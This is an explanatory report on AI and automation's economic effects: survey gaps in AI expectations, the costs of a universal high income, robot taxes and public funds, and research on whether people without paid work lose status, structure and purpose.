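Americans mostly expect AI to bring economic growth but not more jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October 2026 CivicScience poll of more than 7,300 adults. Those who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who did not by 10 percentage points, but those who did not think it would create more jobs outnumbered those who did by 30 points. In an earlier survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by Anthropic (2026), job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state, at 64% overall.

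Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, tried to find out why expectations differ. In August 2026 they asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions. The table also draws on 박 (2026), who summarizes the results in Korean in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*.

| Question | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
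| Share of own working time AI could cover by 2030, average | 28% | 75% |
| AI able to do at least 80% of own work by 2030 | 5% | more than half |
| AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less | 26% | 59% |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the answers, median | 5.4% | 17.1% |

(The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the fourth only those who use AI at work.)

Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree about what AI will be able to do and how much time it saves, not about how it affects the labour market. This is evidence against the idea that the public is afraid only because it misunderstands economics.

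The researchers calculated the growth rates by putting each person's answers into the economic model behind the three scenarios. Nobody in the survey forecast these rates directly, so they call for more caution, and a mistake in the model would affect both groups. The results for the public do seem stable, as a second survey in September gave 5.6%.

Anthropic's staff use the most advanced AI every day, so they may know better what it can do. But they also chose to work at an AI company and may profit from its success. Much of their work is programming, in which AI has improved unusually fast. Cooks and plumbers who expect less from AI by 2030 could be right about their own work. The survey provides little information about robots.

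### What a universal high income would cost

Musk has not said how much a universal high income would be. Take $60,000 a year for each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States:

270 million × $60,000 = $16.2 trillion

That is 52% of a GDP of $31 trillion, and more than twice current federal spending. GDP is about $115,000 per adult, so a flat 52% tax on all of it, on top of existing taxes, would pay for the scheme. Someone with no other income would gain $60,000. Someone with $115,000 would pay about as much as they received, and someone with $300,000 would be about $96,000 worse off. The net redistribution would therefore be much smaller than $16.2 trillion. But such a high tax would lead many people to work less, and the economy still depends on their work.

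Growth could make the scheme affordable. If the payment stayed at $60,000 in today's money and the number of adults did not change, the scheme would cost a fifth of GDP once GDP reached $81 trillion.

| Growth per year | Years until the payment costs a fifth of GDP |
|---|---|
| 2%, as in the scenario without AI | 49 |
| 5.4%, from the public's answers | 18 |
| 15%, as in the extreme scenario | 7 |
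| 17.1%, from the staff's answers | 6 |

If the economy grew at the rates that Anthropic's staff implicitly expect, a universal high income would be affordable before 2035. By then, GDP per adult would be $300,000. The payment would be high by today's standards, but people living on it alone would have only a fifth of the average and would be bidding for houses against people with far more. This gap matters if people care about what Keynes called relative needs.

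Musk promises abundance for "everyone in the world". Paying $60,000 a year to each of the world's roughly 5.8 billion adults would cost about $350 trillion, three times the world's present annual output. Most countries have no large AI or robot companies to tax, so they would rely on the generosity of the countries that do.

At Davos, Fink asked Musk how to make sure the gains would be widely shared. Musk replied that AI companies will look for as many customers as they can and that the price of AI is falling quickly. This is a good reason to expect cheap AI, but a company only wants customers who can pay. "The Triple Revolution" made the same point in 1964 about people who lose their income when they lose their jobs. Cheap goods reduce the income a person needs, but somebody without wages, savings or public support has none. As money.ro's article observes, a universal high income would require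 a political decision to redistribute, and Musk does not say who will own the robots.

### The case for and against a robot tax

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates suggested in 2017 that governments should tax robots that replace workers. The usual objection from economists is that robots are a means of production, and taxing them makes production less efficient. On this view, the government should let firms produce as cheaply as possible and then tax the incomes of the people who gain.

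The objection assumes that the government can target taxes precisely enough. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles modeled an economy in which robots lower the pay of routine workers and raise the pay of others. An income tax cannot distinguish a routine worker from someone in a better-paid occupation who earns the same by working fewer hours. If the government is too generous to people with low incomes, some better-paid workers will cut their hours to qualify. A robot tax narrows the wage gap directly, so the government needs less of that redistribution.

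Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles concluded that a robot tax is worthwhile only until today's routine workers, who can no longer retrain, have retired. After that, the best tax on robots is zero, because young people can choose other occupations and a permanent tax would weaken their reason to do so. This argument depends on young people having non-routine occupations to enter, so it would not hold under full automation.

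In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning used evidence of how robots affect wages, including Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for American regions, to calculate that the best tax on robots would be 1% to 3.7% of their value. They also showed that the best tax may fall as automation advances, even if inequality rises. Greater inequality makes redistribution more valuable, but when robots do more of the work, discouraging their use also sacrifices more output.

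A tax of that size would hardly slow automation. A 3.7% tax would add $1,850 to the price of the $50,000 humanoid in the earlier example, raising the cost of a human-equivalent hour of its work from $25.00 to $25.23. The tax would not pay for a universal high income either. American factories installed about 38,500 industrial robots in 2025. If each cost $50,000, a 3.7% tax on them would raise $71 million, or 26 cents per adult.

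A government would also have to define a robot. The ISO definition excludes single-purpose machines and software, which can also replace people. Firms would have a reason to buy machines that fall just outside the definition or to produce abroad.

A simpler reform would be to stop taxing machines less than labour. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. Closing that gap would remove one cause of so-so automation, and no one would have to distinguish robots from other equipment.

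South Korea did something like this in 2017 by reducing a subsidy for automation rather than taxing robots directly. Newspapers called it the world's first robot tax. Firms could deduct 3 to 7% of their spending on automation and similar equipment from their tax bill, depending on their size, and the government cut the rate by up to two percentage points for the larger firms. For a company with a $1 million production line, a cut from 3% to 1% meant $20,000 more in tax. South Korea had 710 robots per 10,000 factory workers that year and 1,220 in the 2024 data, so the change evidently didn't stop firms from automating, though they might have bought even more robots without it.

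### Public ownership funds

Another way to support people without wages is to give them a share of the machines through a public fund that owns shares in companies and pays the returns to everybody. Alaska has run a fund of this kind with its oil revenue since the 1970s, and it paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. Norway's fund, the largest in the world, holds about $2 trillion for 5.6 million people, or more than $350,000 each. The Norwegian government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, or nearly $11,000 per person, through its budget instead of sending cheques.

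To pay every American adult $60,000 at the Norwegian rate, a fund would need

$16.2 trillion ÷ 0.03 = $540 trillion

American households own roughly $180 trillion. A fund with a tenth of that could pay each adult about $2,000 a year. A fund is attractive because its payments would grow with capital income, without new legislation. If automation made the assets five times as valuable, the same stake would pay each adult $10,000 a year.

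The government first has to acquire the shares. If it buys them at the market price, that price already includes the profits investors expect, so the public gains only to the extent that robots turn out to be more profitable than expected. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a different method in 2021. Large companies would pay an annual tax of 2.5% of their value in the form of shares, landowners would pay a similar tax in cash, and the fund would distribute the proceeds to all adults. Existing shareholders would bear the cost of the company tax because the new shares would dilute theirs.

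A fund also gives politicians power over companies and a large sum of money to argue about. In 2016, when oil revenue collapsed, Alaska's governor cut the dividend to about half what the usual formula would have given. An income that replaced wages would need much stronger protection than Alaska's dividend had, since people could not go back to work when it fell.

### Taxing an economy with little labour income

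The US federal government gets more than 80% of its revenue from individual income tax and payroll taxes, and most of that comes from wages. If wages shrink, the government loses revenue just as more people need support. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood asked what governments should tax instead and divided the problem into two stages.

In the first stage, machines replace most human work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that taxes on consumption could then become the main source of revenue. Both workers and people who live on wealth pay these taxes, which don't discourage investment in new machines, as a tax on profits can. Consumption taxes usually make work less rewarding because wages buy less, but this matters much less when little production depends on people's work. The flat tax in the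 $60,000 example would do less harm for the same reason.

In the second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use much of it themselves, for example to build more computers and power stations. Human consumption could become a small part of the economy, so a tax on it would raise relatively little. Governments would then have to tax the systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a forest, where taking more now leaves less to grow.

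Suppose the systems own $10 trillion of capital, which would grow by 15% a year if untaxed. A tax of 12% a year gives people $1.2 trillion at first, but the capital then grows by only 3% a year. A tax of 5% gives them $0.5 trillion at first and lets the capital grow by 10% a year. The lower tax yields more each year from about the fourteenth year. The choice of rate therefore depends on how patient people are, and those who have just lost their wages have good reason to want more money sooner.

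## Whether people without paid work lose their sense of purpose

Taxes or a public fund could replace wages, but most people get more than money from a job. Elon Musk, who expects a universal high income, asked at a technology conference in Paris in May 2024 whether people's lives would have meaning if machines could do everything better than they could. Keynes and Arendt had similar worries decades earlier.

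People who lose their jobs can lose four different things. They lose income. They lose status, because most people expect a healthy adult of working age to have a job. They lose the daily structure that working hours provide. They may also lose their usefulness, if nobody needs what they do any more. A universal high income would replace only the income, so it matters how much harm the other losses do. Researchers have learned most from events that change some of these things and leave others alone:

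| Event | Income | Status | Daily structure | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A village's only factory closes | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| A long-term unemployed person retires | About the same | Rises | The same | The same |
| A person gets paid work instead of the same sum in cash | The same | May rise | Rises a little | Rises |
| A worker gets extra money | Rises | The same | The same | The same |

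### A village where nearly everyone lost their job

The best-known study of life without work comes from Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose textile factory closed in 1929. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) reported that only 80 of the village's 1,500 inhabitants still had work. Researchers studied Marienthal from November 1931 to May 1932 (University of Graz, *The Marienthal Study*). To avoid appearing as observers, they handed out clothes, ran a sewing class and arranged medical consultations while taking notes. Their material included 62 life histories, time sheets from 80 people and records on 478 families (Migrant Knowledge, 2020).

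Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, in *Marienthal*, first published in 1933, sorted the families by attitude:

| Attitude | Share of families | Monthly income per adult, in schillings |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken: still making plans and looking for work | 23% | 34 |
| Resigned: orderly homes, but no plans or hopes | 70% | 30 |
| In despair: orderly homes, but deeply depressed | 2% | 25 |
| Apathetic: neglecting home and children | 5% | 19 |

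(The incomes count each child as part of an adult.)

People had far more free time but did less with it. The workers' library lent 49% fewer books in 1931 than in 1929, even though it had stopped charging for loans. The glee club lost 62% of its members between 1927 and 1931, and the Social Democratic Party lost a third. But the party's cremation society gained members, because it saved families from a large bill when somebody died.

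Marienthal is good evidence that losing everything at once does great harm, but it can't separate the effects of idleness from those of poverty. Incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages, and attitudes followed income closely. A difference of about five schillings a month could decide whether a family repaired its children's shoes or kept the children at home. The villagers may also have seemed more passive than the original workforce because sixty people, probably some of the most energetic, had emigrated. The researchers also had political interests. Clavey (2019) places their work within Austrian Marxist debates about the future of the working class, in which it mattered greatly whether unemployment made workers rebellious or apathetic.

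### Whether money is enough

If poverty caused most of the harm in Marienthal, giving people money should undo most of it. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had no legal right to work. For two months they offered one randomly chosen group a part-time job, paid a second group the same amount just for answering weekly surveys, and paid a third group only a small fee.

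The researchers measured wellbeing with an index of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar measures. Work raised the index by 0.21 units. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance, even though the money at least doubled what people could consume each day. The job reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, almost as much as the difference before the trial between refugees who had lost a loved one in the violence in Myanmar and those who had not.

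University of Chicago Urban Labs' *OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study (ORUS)* (2024) describes a trial in which the research organisation OpenResearch paid 1,000 low-income adults in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, and paid a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Recipients' mental health improved at first, but the gain had shrunk by the end. Their employment rate was two percentage points lower than the control group's in the second and third years, and those with jobs worked 1.3 fewer hours a week.

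Recipients mostly spent the extra hours on leisure. Eva Vivalt, one of the economists who ran the trial, told CBS News that this was a good result if people valued the leisure. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, the cash also made recipients rate work as more important, both for individuals and for society.

Lottery winners behave in much the same way. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues compared Swedes who had won prizes of different sizes by chance. A prize of about $140,000, almost six years' income for a typical Swede, lowered a winner's yearly earnings by only 5.5% of the average, mainly because winners worked fewer hours. The effect lasted more than ten years. In a 2020 study, three of the same economists found that large prizes made winners more satisfied with their lives for more than a decade, though the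 effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller.

These results suggest that money does not make most people stop working, but the sums were far smaller than a universal high income. In the previous section's example, every American adult received $60,000 a year, five times what OpenResearch paid. Over 40 years, at 2% interest, that income is worth about the same as a $1.6 million prize. Swedish winners cut their yearly earnings by about 1.1% of the prize. If Americans responded in the same proportion, they would earn about $18,000 a year less, and many would still work. This extrapolates far from the Swedish estimate and assumes that employers still want to hire people.

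### The status of having a job

When unemployed people retire, their days hardly change, because they had no job to leave. What changes is that nobody expects them to look for one. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, used this to measure the harm that comes from failing to meet expectations. In their theory,

wellbeing = benefit from goods, services and leisure + benefit from living up to what others expect of someone like you

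Retirement leaves the first part almost unchanged for an unemployed person and raises the second.

A German survey asks the same people every year how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. Among 696 respondents who had been unemployed for at least two years, average satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 when they retired, and it stayed higher in the following years. Among about 2,100 who retired from a job, average satisfaction stayed near 7.2. Retirement closed about a third of the gap between the two groups. Much of the remaining gap may come from other differences, since the unemployed were also poorer and less healthy.

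Hetschko and his co-authors found that men who retired from unemployment gained 0.41 points more than men who retired from a job, after allowing for changes in health, income and family life. For women without earlier long spells of unemployment, the difference was only 0.03 points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers' explanation fits men better, perhaps because people expected these men, more than women, to have a job.

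Relief could also explain part of the gain, because a pension is secure, while an unemployed person may fear losing benefits or having to take an unsuitable job. The researchers allowed for whether people had been looking for work, but they could not account for every worry of this kind. People probably did not choose to retire because they had begun to feel better, since German rules forced many of the unemployed to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension. The published version, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), also attributes the gain to a change in what society expects.

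Other research supports this explanation. The economist Andrew Clark found that the gap in wellbeing between employed and unemployed people in Britain was smaller in regions with high unemployment, where being out of work is more normal. Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive found a smaller gap in Swiss communities whose voters gave less support to cutting unemployment benefits, a sign of a weaker work ethic.

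### Empty days

The unemployed men of Marienthal lost track of time, and Lazarsfeld called free time a "delusive gift". Of a hundred men, 88 did not wear a watch. One man filling in a time sheet for the day wrote of the late morning only that "in the meantime midday comes around". The researchers also timed people on the main street from a hidden window and found that the men walked more slowly than the women and stopped more often.

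Women still had meals to cook and clothes to mend, so their days kept their structure. But most of them wanted to go back to the factory, even those who remembered doing housework late into the night after a shift. Keeping busy at home was evidently not enough for one woman, who said she wanted to return "not only for the money" and that she felt barely alive between her own four walls.

Hussam and colleagues tested the value of structure directly by giving some of the refugees with jobs a calendar that showed every working day in advance, and telling the others their schedule week by week. The calendar made no difference to wellbeing. Refugees who had been most idle before the trial also gained no more from the job than the rest. This is only weak evidence that structure doesn't matter, since everyone with a job had some regular hours. The German retirees provide better evidence, because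 their satisfaction rose while their days stayed just as empty.

Unemployed people can also enjoy their days and still be dissatisfied with their lives. In a 2010 study, Andreas Knabe and co-authors found that long-term unemployed Germans felt sadder than employed people during the same activities. But they spent more of their time on pleasant activities, so their average mood over the day was about the same. They were still much less satisfied with their lives as a whole. Pleasant leisure may therefore not be enough for people who think they ought to be doing something else.

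### Feeling useful

Workers in the refugee camp had the simple job of walking around their part of the camp four times a day and counting what their neighbours were doing. It took about 7.5 hours a week, half the working week Keynes imagined for his grandchildren's generation. Yet 69% of the workers were willing to do another week without pay. Of these, 77% still chose the unpaid work over earning about $2.50 for an easier activity.

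To find out why the job helped, the researchers asked people to rank their own value to their family. Work raised this ranking by 0.17 standard deviations more than cash did. Almost all of the difference came from men, who ranked themselves higher when they had a job and lower when they received only cash. Women ranked themselves higher in both cases. The men's families received the same money either way, so earning it seems to have mattered to them.

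The evidence for other explanations was weaker. Workers had only slightly more conversations than people who received cash, and mostly on days when they weren't working. Their standing in the wider community changed little once the researchers allowed for their standing in the family. Hussam and her co-authors did not vary these features of the job separately, apart from the calendar, so they can't be sure which one mattered. They also warn against applying their results to other places and kinds of work. The job lasted only two months, the employer was kind, and the participants were refugees with almost nothing else to do.

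### What robots have done to workers' health

So far, robots have changed far more jobs than they have made unnecessary, and some workers are healthier as a result. Rania Gihleb and co-authors found in *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health* (2022) that annual injuries fell by about 1.2 per 100 workers for each standard deviation increase in an American area's exposure to robots. German workers in industries that added robots had less physically demanding jobs and were less likely to be disabled, but their mental health showed no clear change.

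Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026) found in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* that between 2004 and 2016, each additional robot per 1,000 workers in an American area lowered yearly applications for federal disability insurance by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents. The fall was largest among people aged 55 to 64, at about 13 per 100,000, and more people of that age had jobs. Robots may have taken over the tasks that wore these workers out, and a stronger local job market may also have kept them in work.

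This seems to contradict Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that more people claimed disability benefits in areas that gained robots between 1990 and 2007. The results probably differ because the studies cover different periods. Altindag and colleagues found no reduction in disability applications for periods that ended in 2013, and a clear reduction only for periods that ended in 2015 or later. By then, areas with more robots were gaining jobs.

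The car industry's recovery after 2009 is an obvious alternative explanation, because car makers installed 81% of the new American robots. Altindag and colleagues allowed for changes in car industry employment and, in another test, left out the recession years. The result held in both tests, but it still depends on about two industries. The researchers cite mixed evidence from other countries. Robots reduced workplace accidents in Italy but increased sick leave in Norwegian factories, partly because routine workers had more muscle and joint problems.

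Robots seem to have done much more harm where people lost their jobs. In *Death by Robots?* (2022), Rourke O'Brien, Elizabeth Bair and Atheendar Venkataramani studied areas of the United States from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and nearly 4 more per 100,000 women of that age. Overdoses rose among men of all working ages, and suicides rose among middle-aged men.

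Lost wages, lost health insurance and the spread of opioids could also explain these deaths, so the deaths alone can't show that people died because they had lost their purpose. The harm was smaller in states with more generous welfare programmes, which suggests that money and medical care explain a good part of it. O'Brien and his co-authors also compared areas in much the same way as Acemoglu and Restrepo, so another shock to car towns would affect the results of both studies.

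Robots can also make a job feel less worthwhile to the people who keep it. In *Robots, meaning, and self-determination* (2024), Milena Nikolova, Femke Cnossen and Boris Nikolaev combined surveys of European workers with robot counts for 14 industries in 20 countries. When the number of robots per worker doubled, workers' ratings of their work's meaning and their own autonomy each fell by about 1%. Working with computers, which leaves people in control of a machine, helped them keep their autonomy. The effect of robots is small, but it shows that keeping people in jobs does not by itself protect their sense of purpose.

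### Games, community work and artificial purposes

The philosopher John Danaher thinks the end of work would be good. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that most jobs are bad for people, because employers control their time, pay is often insecure and work crowds out the rest of life. He worries more about machines also making scientific discoveries and solving social problems, because human effort would then no longer affect anything important.

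Danaher's answer is a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to games, sports, crafts and friendships. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A climber could take a cable car to the summit but prefers to climb because it takes skill.

The trouble with this utopia is that nothing outside the game depends on the result. A surgeon who saves a patient has achieved something that matters even to people with no interest in surgery. Danaher can reply that the skill and friendship in a game are real, and that few jobs save lives. But as Hussam and colleagues point out, the refugees could have organised a count of their neighbours' activities themselves, and they didn't. The activity became valuable once somebody employed them to do it. People who could choose among many games, and had the money to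 enjoy them, might be easier to satisfy than the refugees.

The economist Daniel Susskind expects people without paid work to need more help finding purpose. In *A World Without Work* (2020), he proposes a conditional basic income for people who contribute to their community, for example by caring for others, teaching or making art. He also wants governments to have policies for leisure, as they now have for employment.

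Susskind's proposal would let officials decide which activities count as a contribution, and people who depended on the payment could hardly refuse to go along with a government's idea of a good life. Another criticism is that the activities would be pointless if machines could do them better. The evidence from the refugee camp is more favourable to Susskind, since even a very simple job helped. When Jahoda returned to Marienthal in late 1933, she came to think that only work of some kind could overcome the villagers' resignation. She therefore supported the work scheme of Austria's new authoritarian government, although she opposed the government itself. The danger of giving officials this power was also evident there, since the government pressed unemployed people into the scheme.

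In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a world where even Susskind's community work would be unnecessary. He distinguishes a society where machines do all the jobs from one where they are also better at everything else people do for practical reasons. In the second, a robot would be a better parent, a pill would replace exercise, and nobody would need to study to learn something.

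Bostrom thinks life could still be good. People would have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, and other people could give them purposes. For example, a friend might want you in particular to sing at her wedding, even if a machine could sing better.

The hardest problem for Bostrom comes from the technology he imagines for altering how people think and feel. If a drug could remove boredom, a person could spend a lifetime counting blades of grass, as in the philosopher John Rawls's example, and be as absorbed as any scientist. Feeling that life has a purpose would then be no evidence that it has one. Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from leading a boring life. He suggests that people could adjust their interests towards things that deserve attention, but this helps only if enough such things remain when nothing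 needs to be done.

### Idle people among workers

Nearly everyone in these studies grew up expecting to work, in a society that depended on work. If nobody needed a job, being without one would carry little shame. The German evidence suggests that reducing the shame would remove a substantial part of the harm, at least for men.

Retired people are the closest thing we have to a society without work. Millions of them live on a secure income, and nobody expects them to have a job. The Germans who retired from work were as satisfied afterwards as before. But they had worked for decades and could feel that they had done their share, which a 25-year-old who had never worked could not. When the researchers in Marienthal held an essay competition on how young people saw their future, the five apprentices described particular careers, while the other ten entrants wrote only in general terms, about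 socialism or a world revolution. Fifteen essays are very little evidence, but hardly anyone has studied young people who have enough money and expect never to work.

New social expectations might not be enough. In the refugee camp, only 11% of the participants had worked in the month before the trial, and in Marienthal about three quarters of families lived on unemployment payments. In both places, people without jobs were surrounded by others like them, yet work still helped the refugees and most people in Marienthal were resigned. Jahoda and colleagues suspected that being unemployed together helped somewhat, and that people would begin to despair at a higher income in places where only some had lost their jobs. Expectations can also outlast the jobs. The men in the camp still thought of themselves as breadwinners when there was almost no work.

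The cash trials have the opposite limitation, because the recipients lived among people who still worked. Someone in Texas who used the $1,000 to take Tuesdays off would have found most friends at work. Clubs, choirs and sports teams might flourish if everybody had Tuesdays off. They did not flourish in Marienthal, but people there could barely afford food.

The loss of usefulness is the hardest to study because people in all of these places still needed one another. The refugees' families needed money, and the women of Marienthal had children to feed and clothe. Household robots could also take over much of the work of feeding and clothing children. Nobody has yet lived in a society where no one needs anyone else's help. Even the idle rich, whose unhappiness worried Keynes, could always choose to do something that other people needed.
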